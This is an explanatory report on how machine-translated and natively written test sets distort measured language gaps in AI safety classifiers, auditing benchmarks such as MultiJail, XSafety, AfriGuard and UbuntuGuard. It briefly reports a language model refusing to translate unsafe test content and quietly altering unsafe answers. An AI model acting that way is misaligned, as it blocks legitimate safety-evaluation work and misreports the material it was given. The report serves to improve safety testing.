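# Machine-translated and natively written harmful text as test data for safety classifiers

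## What is being tested, and how translation can distort the result

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels a user's prompt to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, as harmful or safe, usually based on a numerical score. Companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots to stop dangerous requests and answers. Developers test the classifiers mostly in English, but people write to chatbots in hundreds of languages, so anyone who builds, buys or regulates them needs to know how much accuracy they lose in other languages. This loss is called the language gap, and it equals the classifier's performance in English minus its performance in another language.

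Most testers measure the language gap by translating an English test set with a dedicated translation system or a general language model, then comparing the classifier's scores on the two versions. Studies differ on whether this understates or overstates the gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small study of unsafe chatbot replies to machine-translated prompts, treats its figures as a lower bound, on the ground that English-centred classifiers do much worse on prompts fully adapted to African languages. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of general knowledge in 31 languages, suggests the opposite. Every model scored lower on machine-translated questions than on human translations of the same questions, by 2 to 34%, and a loss of that kind would make the language gap look too large. The two can both be right, because translation changes a text in several ways, some of which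 raise the score while others lower it.

### From a score to a verdict

Many safety classifiers are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The model gives each word a probability, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for seven Southeast Asian languages and English, scores classifiers this way. Some commercial services return only a grade such as low, medium or high, which a tester has to turn into numbers.

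A threshold turns the classifier's score into a decision. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for Bangla prompts that refuses any prompt with an unsafe score of 0.43 or more. A prompt that scores lower goes to review if the classifier is too unsure of its class, and otherwise it passes. The developers chose 0.43 using a development set of 348 prompts, to balance catching harm against raising false alarms, and kept a second setting of 0.35 for uses that need to catch more. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, and some of those will be on harmless text.

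Replies need a more complex rule, because a classifier can score them while the chatbot is still writing. The model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) produces a probability at every position in the reply. A rule that needed only one high value would fire on stray spikes, while one that needed a long run of high values would miss harmful replies of two or three words. The rule therefore combines conditions, and once it fires, the verdict stays harmful. Test results always depend on the rule and threshold as well as the classifier.

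### Recall, false positives, F1 and AUPRC

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful and 300 harmless messages, and the classifier gives these verdicts at its threshold (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 30 of 300, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 110, or 73%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, here 2 × 0.80 × 0.73 / (0.80 + 0.73) = 0.76.

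F1 depends on the share of harmful items in the test as well as on the classifier. If the test had 900 harmless messages instead of 300, the same 10% false positive rate would raise the number of false alarms to 90 and lower precision to 47% and F1 to 0.59, even though the classifier had not changed. Two F1 figures from different languages are comparable only if harmful items make up the same share of both tests.

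AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures a classifier's performance across all thresholds. The tester calculates precision and recall at each threshold, plots one against the other and takes the area under the curve. A classifier that scores every harmful item above every harmless one gets 1, or 100 on the percentage scale that many papers use. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items in the test. AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can have a high AUPRC and still perform badly at the threshold chosen for it. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 95.6 for its smallest classifier on one set of prompts, but the classifier flags 32.3% of the harmless prompts in that set.

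Many multilingual test sets contain no harmless items. Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, ran five classifiers on four multilingual test sets, three of which contain only prompts labelled harmful. Those three measure only recall, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100%. The fourth also contains harmless prompts, and the two strongest classifiers flagged too many of them. The gap between their accuracy on harmful prompts and on harmless ones was largest in languages such as Swahili, Thai and Hindi.

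The false-positive rate alone is just as misleading. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested a keyword list with Hindi words in Devanagari script on Hindi text written in Latin letters. The list flagged no harmless messages, giving Hindi the lowest false-positive rate of any language, but it also missed all the hateful ones.

### How testers get text in other languages

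Sources of non-English test text differ in how much of an English original they keep. Raw machine translation keeps nearly all of it. *CREST* (2025) translated an English safety dataset with open translation systems for some languages and with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 for others, telling the language models to preserve meaning and tone.

In post-edited translation, a person corrects the machine's output. For the general part of their test, Tasawong and colleagues took 600 items from three English sets, ran them through Google's translation system and had bilingual annotators edit the result. They didn't have the annotators translate from scratch because each would have produced a different translation. Starting from the machine's version, the annotators produced nearly identical texts, which suggests that even a careful edit keeps much of the machine's phrasing.

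Human translation starts from the English text without a machine draft. MultiJail, a widely used set of 315 English prompts translated into nine other languages, describes its translators as native speakers. For localized text, also called transcreated text, someone rewrites the translation with local references, idiom or harms. The rewriting can be slight. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated and localized versions of the same harmful prompts, and the localized version mainly replaces one element of a template with a local one. Localization can also come before translation. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapted English items to a culture and then used Google Translate, so the references are local but the wording is machine-translated. It kept an item only if its safety label stayed the same after the item was translated back into English.

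Natively written text is composed by a native speaker in the target language, without an English source. Aya red-teaming, one of the sets that Vajjala used, has about 900 prompts per language with harms specific to the region. Testers can also collect text that native speakers have already written on forums or in chat logs. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) sorts toxicity datasets into similar categories: natural, translated, transcreated, synthetic and mixed. Synthetic text comes from a language model. If the model composes it directly in the target language, the text is neither translated nor written by a native speaker.

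Translation dominates for practical reasons. *PluraMath* (2026), on mathematics tests, attributes this to the high cost of collecting native data. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) observes that the language communities most in need of native tests are the least likely to have the means to make them. Translation software can immediately produce tests in any language it supports. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) tracks the 100 most spoken languages and uses Google's system to translate every test that lacks a human version.

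Translation also produces parallel items, which are versions of the same text in different languages that a tester can compare pair by pair. If a classifier flags the English version but passes the Thai one, language is the likely cause, because the topic and degree of harm are supposed to be the same. English and Thai sets written separately cannot be paired this way, so a difference in the classifier's results may only mean that the Thai writers chose harder cases.

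### What the test should estimate

The test should measure how well the classifier performs on what people write in the language, judged by a standard that suits the people who use it. That writing includes slang, misspellings, mixed languages, local scams and local insults, as well as harmless messages that resemble them. A classifier that checks chatbot replies should instead be tested on what chatbots produce in that language. A translated test measures performance on translations. Sabadin and colleagues, who all have ties to a company that sells harm-detection software, object that translated text does not reflect how people speak.

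Some evidence from outside safety suggests that replacing native text with translations matters. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports agreement with local human judgment of 0.68 for localized tests and 0.47 for translated tests. In *MultiLoKo*, a model's scores on locally written questions and on questions translated from English differed by up to 22 points in some languages. Neither result shows whether translated tests would overstate or understate a safety classifier's performance.

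### The bias of a translated test

Write E for the classifier's performance on an English test, T for its performance on translated text in another language and N for its performance on native text in that language. Performance can be recall, F1 or any other measure on which higher is better. The gap on translated text is E − T and the gap on native text is E − N. The bias of the translated test is the difference between them:

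(E − T) − (E − N) = N − T

A positive value means the classifier does better on native text than on translations, so the translated test overstates the gap, while a negative value means the test understates it. Performance on English cancels out, leaving a comparison of two kinds of text in one language.

The English score cancels out only if both gaps use the same one, and often they do not. SEA-SafeguardBench pairs every item with an English version. On its post-edited translations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 (the 8-billion-parameter version) has an AUPRC of 93.9 in English and 90.4 on average in the Southeast Asian languages, a gap of 3.5 points. On the prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics, the figures are 97.3 and 95.7, a gap of 1.6. The gaps differ by 1.9 points, while N − T is 5.3. The other 3.4 points arise because the local prompts were also easier to classify in English.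 With two English scores, the bias is N − T minus the change in English, and testers should report which formula they used.

The difference N − T has four parts. Each is the change in the classifier's performance after one step in a hypothetical conversion of the translated test into the native one. First, an editor corrects the translation errors. Second, a native speaker rewrites each sentence the way people would naturally write it. Third, native speakers relabel every item, replacing the labels carried over from English. Fourth, writers replace the English subject matter with what people in that language write about. The four changes add up to N − T. Doing the steps in another order may change the size of individual parts, because the parts interact, but not their sum.

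Translation errors should inflate the gap. When a mistranslation makes a harmful request harmless, a classifier that correctly passes it is scored as missing harmful text. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found such cases in MultiJail, including a phrase for starting a car without its key that was translated as warming the car. Dan and colleagues note that translation systems can also add toxicity. If a translation adds an insult to a harmless sentence, the test counts a correct flag as a false positive. Occasionally an error makes harmful text easier to detect, for instance when the software leaves a revealing English word untranslated.

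English-like wording probably has the opposite effect. Translated text has regular traits, called translationese, that distinguish it from text first written in the language. A classifier that learned harm from English examples is likely to find a sentence with English structure and plain vocabulary easier to classify than slang or an abbreviation that no English sentence would produce. Tidy translations of harmless messages also lack the friendly swearing that causes false alarms in real ones. Correcting the wording would then lower the score and make this part negative. Softened abuse is the exception, because a classifier may miss a politely translated insult that it would catch in its native form. Tasawong and colleagues allowed their editors to make translations ruder and more harassing, to bring them closer to real use.

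The sign of the label part depends on whose judgments the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on English verdicts will tend to agree with English labels in any language, so switching to local labels turns some of its correct answers into errors and makes this part negative. The switch raises the score of a classifier trained on local judgments. All five classifiers in the study by Vajjala appear to have been trained on labelled data only in English, so a negative sign is the better guess for now. The local standard may also be unsettled. The annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench disagreed more about cultural content than about generic topics, and some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe while others did not. Labels that were already wrong in English, such as MultiJail's harmful label on a question about who is getting married, are less of a worry here. They lower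 the English and translated scores alike, so most of the error cancels in the translated gap.

The effect of subject matter should be negative as well, because English test sets cover harms that English training data also covers, while native text brings in slurs, rumours and taboos that the training data lacks. The effect can appear even in English. On English prompts for content that breaks local taboos in Southeast Asia, Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 56.7, against 93.9 on general English prompts, though disputed labels and a different mix of items account for some of that fall. Native prompts on everyday local topics were easier than the general ones (the 97.3 above), perhaps because the writers were told to write one safe and one unsafe prompt per topic and made the contrast plain. American subject matter can also make a translated prompt hard. In a study of chatbots' refusals rather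 than classifiers, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 flawlessly translated prompts with unusual results. The speakers found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to a US institution.

Parts with opposite signs can cancel. In this invented example the classifier has a recall of 90% in English:

| Test text in the other language | Recall | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation with English labels | 76% | |
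| Translation errors corrected | 82% | +6 |
| Wording made natural | 82% | 0 |
| Native speakers' labels | 82% | 0 |
| Native subject matter | 76% | −6 |

The machine-translated and native tests both give a gap of 14 points, but the translated test is right only by accident. If the testers now post-edit the translations and change nothing else, recall rises to 82% and the gap shrinks to 8 points, so the better translation makes the estimate less accurate. Only a comparison that changes one thing at a time can reveal this problem, because the total N − T cannot.

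### Scores that shift with the language

A classifier may also give every text in one language a higher score than the same text in another, whether or not the text is harmful. The best-known case concerns Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The service will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* page, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that relies on such tools.

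In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored 1.2 million German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines in the original and in English machine translation. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. To check whether the translation software had softened the insults, they repeated the procedure with Italian tweets, and the originals and translations scored almost alike. They also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. Even summaries of random Wikipedia articles scored higher in German. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. The German scores clustered at a few exact values, which suggests a fault in the model, but the service is closed, so outsiders could not look for the cause.

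Such an offset distorts a language gap at a fixed threshold. A test made only of harmful German text would have shown high recall and made German speakers appear better protected than English speakers, because it would not have counted false alarms. AUPRC within German would hardly change, since adding the same amount to every score preserves their order. The offset also appeared in German text machine-translated from Italian, so it was tied to the language rather than to how the text was produced. Such an offset largely cancels out in N − T but remains in both gaps.

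Recent classifiers have the same problem. Sabadin and colleagues ran an open toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and its typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. In work on general decision tasks, *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that the threshold needed to keep errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, with English at 0.52. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), which includes safety classification among its tasks, warns that a threshold checked only in English gives speakers of lower-resource languages less reliable decisions, with nothing to alert them.

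One remedy is to measure the offset on harmless text and subtract it. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) do this in *Omnilingual MT* to compare a classifier's scores across languages and test whether their translation software adds toxicity. They use the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "toxic" that the classifier assigns. For each language, they average the logits over BOUQuET, a collection of professionally written, non-toxic sentences, and subtract this average from every score in that language. Added toxicity is the translation's corrected score minus the source's. They set a threshold for each pair of languages so that about 5% of the harmless translations exceed it, and they ignore any translation for which p is 0.20 or lower. If a language has no baseline, they use uncorrected scores for both the source and the translation.

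In a hypothetical example, a sentence gets a probability of 0.30 in each of two languages, which is a logit of about −0.85. If harmless text has an average logit of −1 in the first language and −4 in the second, subtracting those averages gives corrected scores of 0.15 and 3.15. The sentence looks ordinary in the first language but scores far above typical harmless text in the second.

Someone testing a safety classifier can use the same procedure, or choose a threshold for each language that gives the same false positive rate everywhere and compare recall. Either way, the result describes what the classifier could do after tuning. Users get the classifier with whatever threshold its operator has set, so the report should also include the uncorrected figures. The baseline text can also distort the correction. People wrote BOUQuET in several languages and extended it by hand to the rest, so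 in most languages the baseline presumably rests on translations, and neutral sentences may not have the same offset as heated but harmless ones. Subtracting the offset also does not improve a poor ranking. The classifier that scored Portuguese so much higher than French was close to chance at separating hateful from harmless sentences in both languages, and removing the offset would not change that.

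## Finding out how an existing test set was written

To judge whether a reported language gap is too large or too small, a reader first has to find out what kind of text was used to measure it. This is rarely clear from the abstract. Some papers call machine-translated text "native", and later papers sometimes misreport where a well-known test set came from. The useful evidence is usually in methods sections, footnotes and appendices, especially in the instructions that developers gave to annotators or to a language model.

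### An audit in six steps

1. Find the language in which the author first composed each item. If a test set mixes sources, do this for each source separately.
2. Find out whether a person or a language model composed it. If a model did, look for the instructions it received, which usually specify the language.
3. Identify the translator, whether a person, a dedicated system or a language model, and note the version and date.
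4. Work out what share of the items speakers of the language have read, and what they could change. Reviewers who only score a sample leave the rest of the text as it was.
5. Find out who set the harmful and safe labels, and which language version they were reading.
6. Check all of this in the paper that introduced the test set, because later descriptions are often wrong.

A test set's original language and author determine whether it can contain natural wording and local subject matter. The translator and the amount of review determine how many translation errors remain, and the labelling step determines whose standard the classifier has to meet. Who translates the text matters more for harmful text than for most other text. Mustafa and Wu (2026) report in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that the developers of SafetyBench, a test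 in Chinese and English, found ChatGPT refusing to translate unsafe content and sometimes altering unsafe answers. A test set translated by a language model may therefore be milder than its source.

### MultiJail, XSafety and the guard developers' own sets

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe MultiJail in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They took 15 of its 315 English prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from conversations in which people tried to draw harmful replies from Anthropic's models. They used Google Translate for a pilot study in 30 languages, but hired native speakers to translate MultiJail, to avoid noisy translations. The translators had to preserve the original meaning, so they had little room to substitute local content. A second group of native speakers checked a random subset, with a target pass rate above 97%. A check like this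 can still miss individual errors, such as the mistranslated phrase about starting a car that Zhang and colleagues found.

MultiJail's labels are less reliable than its translations. Deng and colleagues selected harmful conversations using each conversation's score and tags, then kept only the first sentence. A conversation can start harmlessly and turn harmful later, which is probably why the set includes a question about who is getting married.

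XSafety shows why it is important to read a test set's original paper, because later papers can omit the source language or get it wrong. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, collected 200 prompts for each of 14 safety issues. The prompts for 13 of the issues came from a Chinese test, and only the questions about everyday physical dangers were originally in English, so 2,600 of the 2,800 prompts in the English version are translations. However, *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes XSafety as a translation from English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses XSafety for training, describes its translation and proofreading in detail but doesn't mention the source language.

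On XSafety, the English score used to calculate the language gap mostly measures performance on translated text, while the original text is in Chinese. If translation into English makes the prompts harder to classify, the gap for every other language will look smaller than it would against original English. In Wang and colleagues' chatbot tests, an average of 16.7% of replies to the Chinese prompts were unsafe across the models, compared with 8.0% in English and 13.7% to 15.3% in Spanish, French, German and Russian. Chinese had the highest rate of these six languages, but the study's design makes it impossible to separate the effect of the language from the effect of using original text.

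XSafety's translations are also closer to raw machine output than "professional translation" suggests. Google Translate produced them, and professional translators proofread them twice, changing 15.5% in the first round and 3.4% in the second. If those rates count prompts, at least 81% of the translations are unedited machine output. The team removed prompts tied to Chinese culture and asked the proofreaders to adjust sentences that did not express harm the way people in the target culture would. Some items are therefore lightly localized and no longer match the source exactly.

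PolyGuardPrompts comes from the developers of a guard model. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate into 16 languages the test portion of WildGuardMix, an English set of real and model-written exchanges with chatbots, and copied the English labels to the translations. For a human check, they drew 50 items per language, split evenly between this test set and their much larger training set, so speakers saw roughly 25 of about 1,700 test items in each language. The average translation score was 81 out of 100.

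The same reviewers judged whether each English sentence and its translation were harmful. The majority verdicts on the two versions had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the translations preserved the original intent. The figure probably overstates how well they did so, since the same person had little reason to judge the two versions differently. Agreement between different reviewers was only 0.46, so many of the labels would be debatable in any language.

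Kumar and colleagues also tested classifiers on two translated test sets, XSafety and MultiJail. Both were designed to provoke chatbots and lacked harmful and safe labels suitable for classifiers, so the team added labels automatically. With one version of these labels, their Qwen-based classifier had an F1 of 72.1 on XSafety in English and 35.3 in the other languages. On MultiJail the figures were 93.9 and 86.4. The gap between English and the other languages is about five times as large on XSafety. The choice of languages is unlikely to explain this, since XSafety covers only widely used languages and MultiJail includes Swahili and Javanese. Part of the reason may be that nearly all MultiJail prompts count as harmful, which raises F1.

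Other guard developers also start from English. CultureGuard used the language model Mixtral for its cultural adaptation. According to Mustafa and Wu, the changes mostly replace one institution with another, such as a US Social Security number with India's Aadhaar number, and leave the harm categories unchanged. DuoGuard claims support for 29 languages, but 81.4% of its seed data is in English and it tested only four languages.

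| Test set | First composed in | Original author | Translator | Review by speakers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | English | People | Native speakers, 2023 | Random subset | None per prompt; source conversations rated harmful in English |
| XSafety | Chinese (2,600 prompts), English (200) | People | Google Translate, 2023 | All items twice, then a 10% spot check | Safety issue only, from the source tests |
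| PolyGuardPrompts | English | People and language models | GPT-4o | About 25 items per language | Copied from English |
| CultureGuard | English | English source set, adapted by Mixtral | Google Translate | None, by Mustafa and Wu's scoring | English labels, checked by back-translation |

### How common native text is

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 on safety and 10 on general language ability. They class 8 as fully native-authored, 2 as fully translated from English, 2 as fully synthetic and 25 as hybrids. Most of the hybrids include some translated text, and they describe translation from English as the dominant method across the collection.

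The counts are approximate. The reviewers scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, including native data. When the second author rescored 12 benchmarks without seeing the first author's scores, their agreement on native data was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then tightened the definitions and applied them to all 37 benchmarks, but some scores are still odd. MultiJail has a 1, meaning a mix of native text with translated or synthetic text, although the review describes it as a translation from English. It should score 0 under the review's definitions.

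The label "hybrid" is also too broad to show what a test contains. It covers sets as different as RabakBench and LinguaSafe, whose developers put much more work into local language, and PolyGuard's training data, which combines 1.47 million machine-translated items with 0.43 million real conversations. An average over such a mixture cannot show whether a classifier did worse on the translations or on the native text. A tester can find out by splitting the results if the developers release the source of each item. If they release only a total, it is safest to treat the score as a result on translations whenever translations make up most of the set.

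### What "native" can mean

A test set can be in the local language and cover local subjects even if no native speaker wrote any of it, as with the starting queries in XL-SafetyBench. For each of ten countries, a language model wrote 16 candidate queries in the local language for each type of harm, and a second model picked the best four. Two native speakers then ranked these and kept three. Choi and colleagues call the results "native-language" queries, which is accurate because they were not translated from English. But the speakers only chose among a model's sentences, so they could reject an unnatural query but not add slang or misspellings that were missing from the candidates.

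*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) uses the word even more loosely. It covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. Grok 3, a language model from xAI, invented scenarios for each country and wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. The instructions in the appendix require everything to be in English. Three native speakers from the country then judged whether each scenario was plausible and culturally authentic, and labelled each English prompt as safe or unsafe. Google's translation system (May 2026 version) translated the prompts into the African languages only after this labelling. Annotators checked the translations for accuracy and natural phrasing, and the team corrected them to match the English.

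AfriGuard compares model-written English prompts with post-edited machine translations of them into African languages. The paper nevertheless calls the African-language prompts "native" and the English ones "English translations", which reverses the order in which they were written. A reader who saw only the charts would conclude that AfriGuard compares native text with translations into English.

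Azime and colleagues used local judgment where many translated tests do not. In nine of the ten language groups, speakers rated at least 98.8% of the scenarios as authentic, and in the tenth, Wolof, they rated 86% as authentic. Local people also set the labels. AfriGuard therefore deals with much of the label and subject-matter problem in a translated test, but the wording problem remains because a language model first wrote every sentence in English. The subject matter is not entirely local either, since some of the scenarios on which annotators disagreed contained English-centred concepts.

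Azime and colleagues report that nearly half the guard models had a weighted F1 of 53.1% or less on the African-language prompts. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, weighted by the number of each. Because about half the prompts are safe, random guessing would score about 50%, and flagging everything would score about 33%. These guards were therefore little better than guessing, even though the prompts should have been easy to classify. Grok 3 was told to make the safe prompts benign and the unsafe ones highly dangerous, and all three annotators agreed on the label for 98.8% of the prompts on average, after the teams with lower agreement rechecked their work.

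The Llama Guard models and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harmful prompts, while the other guards erred mostly by flagging safe ones. Most models of every kind scored higher in English, and those that identified unsafe intent more reliably often had larger gaps between languages. Among general language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower outside English. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, which had extra training on African languages, scored slightly higher in them than in English, but its English score was only 41.8%. A small or reversed gap can mean that a model is bad at the task in both languages.

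All of these are E − T gaps (English minus translated text). They are good evidence that the guards struggle with African languages even when reviewers have corrected the translations and the topics are African. They cannot show whether the guards would do better or worse on prompts that Hausa or Amharic speakers wrote themselves.

### UbuntuGuard's "full localization"

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, January 2026) starts with queries written by people. In a Google-led project, 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote 8,091 queries in seven languages. *UbuntuGuard* uses a subset of the English ones.

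Language models produced the rest. For each query, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules on how a chatbot in that country should respond. A Llama model and a Qwen model then wrote short dialogues in two versions, one that obeys the policy and one that breaks it. Each dialogue opens with the expert's query, and a model wrote everything after it, including the chatbot replies that the guard has to judge. The label records which version the model was told to write. Google Translate translated the policies and dialogues into the African languages in October 2025. Four volunteers, native speakers of four different languages, each checked 20 policy-dialogue pairs, and an automatic quality score filtered the rest. The final test has 2,307 items in ten languages.

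The guard has to decide whether the replies break the policy, which covers more than harmful content. In one published example, a chatbot breaks the policy by telling a Nigerian user that starting a ministry can be lucrative. Llama Guard 3 uses its own fixed categories of harm and is unlikely to flag that reply, which may explain its low score even in English.

Abdullahi and colleagues tested each guard in three conditions. In the first, the policy and dialogue are both in English. In the "cross-lingual" condition, the dialogue is in an African language and the policy is in English. In "full localization", both are in the African language. This last condition is labelled "fully translated" in two chart captions, which is a better name because nobody adapted anything between the conditions. The table gives F1 for several guards.

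| Guard model | All in English | Dialogue translated | Policy and dialogue translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

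Most of the guards do much worse when the dialogue is in an African language. The exception is PolyGuard, whose scores start low and rise slightly, and which misses more violations in English than in either of the other conditions. The English test is larger, at 2,449 items, and the translation filter removed far more items in some languages than in others, leaving 435 in Swahili and 39 in Nyanja, so the English and African-language scores may come from different mixes of items.

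Only the language of the policy changes from the second condition to the third. With that change, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost almost 30 points, while Qwen3Guard gained 11 and DynaGuard gained 8. Local content is the same in all three conditions, so these differences reflect how well each guard handles machine-translated rules, not local content.

### Whether UbuntuGuard makes translated results a lower bound

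*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* tested a Llama chatbot with English attack prompts machine-translated into five languages. A small version of Llama Guard 3 judged about 9% of the replies unsafe, compared with none in English. The note calls the 9% figure a lower bound, citing UbuntuGuard's finding that guards' F1 falls sharply once prompts are "fully localized to African languages".

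The argument needs evidence that models do worse on native text than on translations, or, for a classifier, that N is lower than T. UbuntuGuard measured E and T but not N. Llama Guard 3's score fell from 50.2 in English to 37.6 with everything translated, a gap of 12.6 points. If it scored 30 on dialogues written by native speakers, the true gap would be 20.2 points, while a score of 45 would make it 5.2. The published results are compatible with either score, so the translated test could understate or overstate the gap. The note appears to have taken "full localization" to mean text adapted to local use, when it means more machine translation.

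Translation errors may even cause some of the drop in score from English, and to that extent native text would raise the score. UbuntuGuard also has no test condition that could separate translation errors from other causes of failure, although the note credits it with doing so. Its developers filtered out poor translations before testing and did not compare the guards' scores on good and bad translations of the same dialogue.

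UbuntuGuard's English dialogues already deal with African institutions, beliefs and disputes, and the seven general-purpose models in the study scored between 94 and 99 on them. The study therefore doesn't show that African subject matter is hard for classifiers. The high scores are only weak evidence that it is easy, since the models had an explicit policy to apply and other models had written the dialogues. But the scores do suggest that most of these models' losses came with the change of language or the translation, not with the topics.

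A better argument for treating 9% as a lower bound concerns the judge, and it would hold even if native speakers had written the prompts. Most guards in UbuntuGuard missed more violations in African languages than in English. If the judge in the note missed unsafe replies in the same way, the true rate was higher than 9%. However, any safe replies the judge wrongly flagged would have inflated the measured rate, and no speaker of the languages checked its verdicts.

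A direct test of the claim about translation would require running the same guards on text that speakers originally wrote in an African language. The UbuntuGuard project may already have such text, because its experts wrote in seven languages and the benchmark used only their English queries.

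## Checking for translation errors and estimating their effect

Translation errors are the first of the four parts of the bias N − T, and the easiest to remove, because a speaker of the language can find them by reading the text. Most of them, such as a wrong preposition in a threat, don't affect a classifier test because the text is still harmful. The errors that do affect it change how harmful the text is or looks, and some raise the score while others lower it.

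### What each kind of error does to the score

The worst translation errors make a harmful prompt harmless. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions. In one Bengali prompt, the translator had rendered "drugs" as "medicine", which turned a question about drug dealing into one about selling medicine. In Chinese, a question about spiking someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Such prompts keep the "harmful" label of the English original, so a classifier that correctly calls them safe is scored as having missed harmful text. This lowers its measured recall in that language and exaggerates the gap with English.

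A softened translation keeps some of the original's harm. For example, the Chinese version of the prompt about starting a car without its key describes the wiring but loses the slang that suggests theft. The harmful label is still defensible, so a classifier that labels the prompt safe has made a real mistake, but a Chinese speaker with the same aim might never write that sentence.

Mistranslating a small word can reverse a prompt's meaning. The English car prompt is about keeping the alarm from going off, while the Bengali one is about not switching the alarm off. A lost "not" can turn an instruction into a warning or the reverse, which can lower a classifier's recall or raise its false positive rate.

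Literal translation of slang caused several of the losses above, but it can also make harmless text look violent. If an English speaker says that a comedian killed the audience, a word-for-word translation may say that people died. Safety terms can be mistranslated in the same way. *Aya Model* (2024), on a language model trained to follow instructions in 101 languages, warns that translation software may translate "toxic" with a word that means poisonous.

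Translation software sometimes leaves text untranslated. Alastruey and colleagues found that all the models they tested tended to produce output in the wrong language, and they had to adjust their quality scores for this. Harmful text left in English is easy for an English-trained classifier to detect, so it raises recall and hides part of the gap.

A language model may also refuse to translate. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) studies systems that translate messages before checking them for toxicity, and it identifies refusal by safety-tuned models as a key risk because the classifier never sees the refused messages. If the developers of a test set keep the refusal message as the "translation", harmless text is labeled harmful, which lowers recall. If they delete the item, the test probably loses some of its most explicit text, which is the easiest for classifiers to detect. Recall on the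 remaining items then falls, and the comparison with English is unfair unless the developers delete the same items from the English set.

The last error is added toxicity, an insult or obscenity in the translation that has no counterpart in the source. It can cause a false alarm on a harmless item, and it makes the harm in a harmful item easier to detect.

| Error | Harmful items | Harmless items | Does the English label still fit? |
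|---|---|---|---|
| Harm lost | Lowers recall | | No |
| Harm softened | Usually lowers recall | | Usually |
| Meaning reversed | Lowers recall if the result is harmless | Raises false positives if the result is harmful | Often not |
| Slang rendered literally | Usually lowers recall | Can raise false positives | Depends on the result |
| Text left in English | Raises recall | Brings the false positive rate closer to the English one | Yes |
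| Refusal kept as the translation | Lowers recall | Little effect | Not on harmful items |
| Toxicity added | Raises recall | Raises false positives | Not always on harmless items |

### How often translation adds toxicity

Researchers have measured added toxicity more than any other error on this list, mainly because developers of translation systems worry about insulting their users. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a Meta translation system for 200 languages, defines added toxicity as toxic words in a translation that were not in the original. It provided the first baseline for this error across so many languages, and Meta released lists of toxic words in all 200 to help detect it.

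The sentences they translated were formal and rarely triggered the problem, so Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used HolisticBias in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*. HolisticBias is a set of 472,991 English sentences that combine templates with nearly 600 descriptions of people by characteristics such as age, disability and religion. None of the English sentences contained a listed word. The team translated the set into 164 languages with one of the Meta models, and the share of translations with a listed word ranged from 0% to 5%. It was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The maximum was 5% partly because the team had removed languages with higher rates, judging the word lists for those languages to be faulty.

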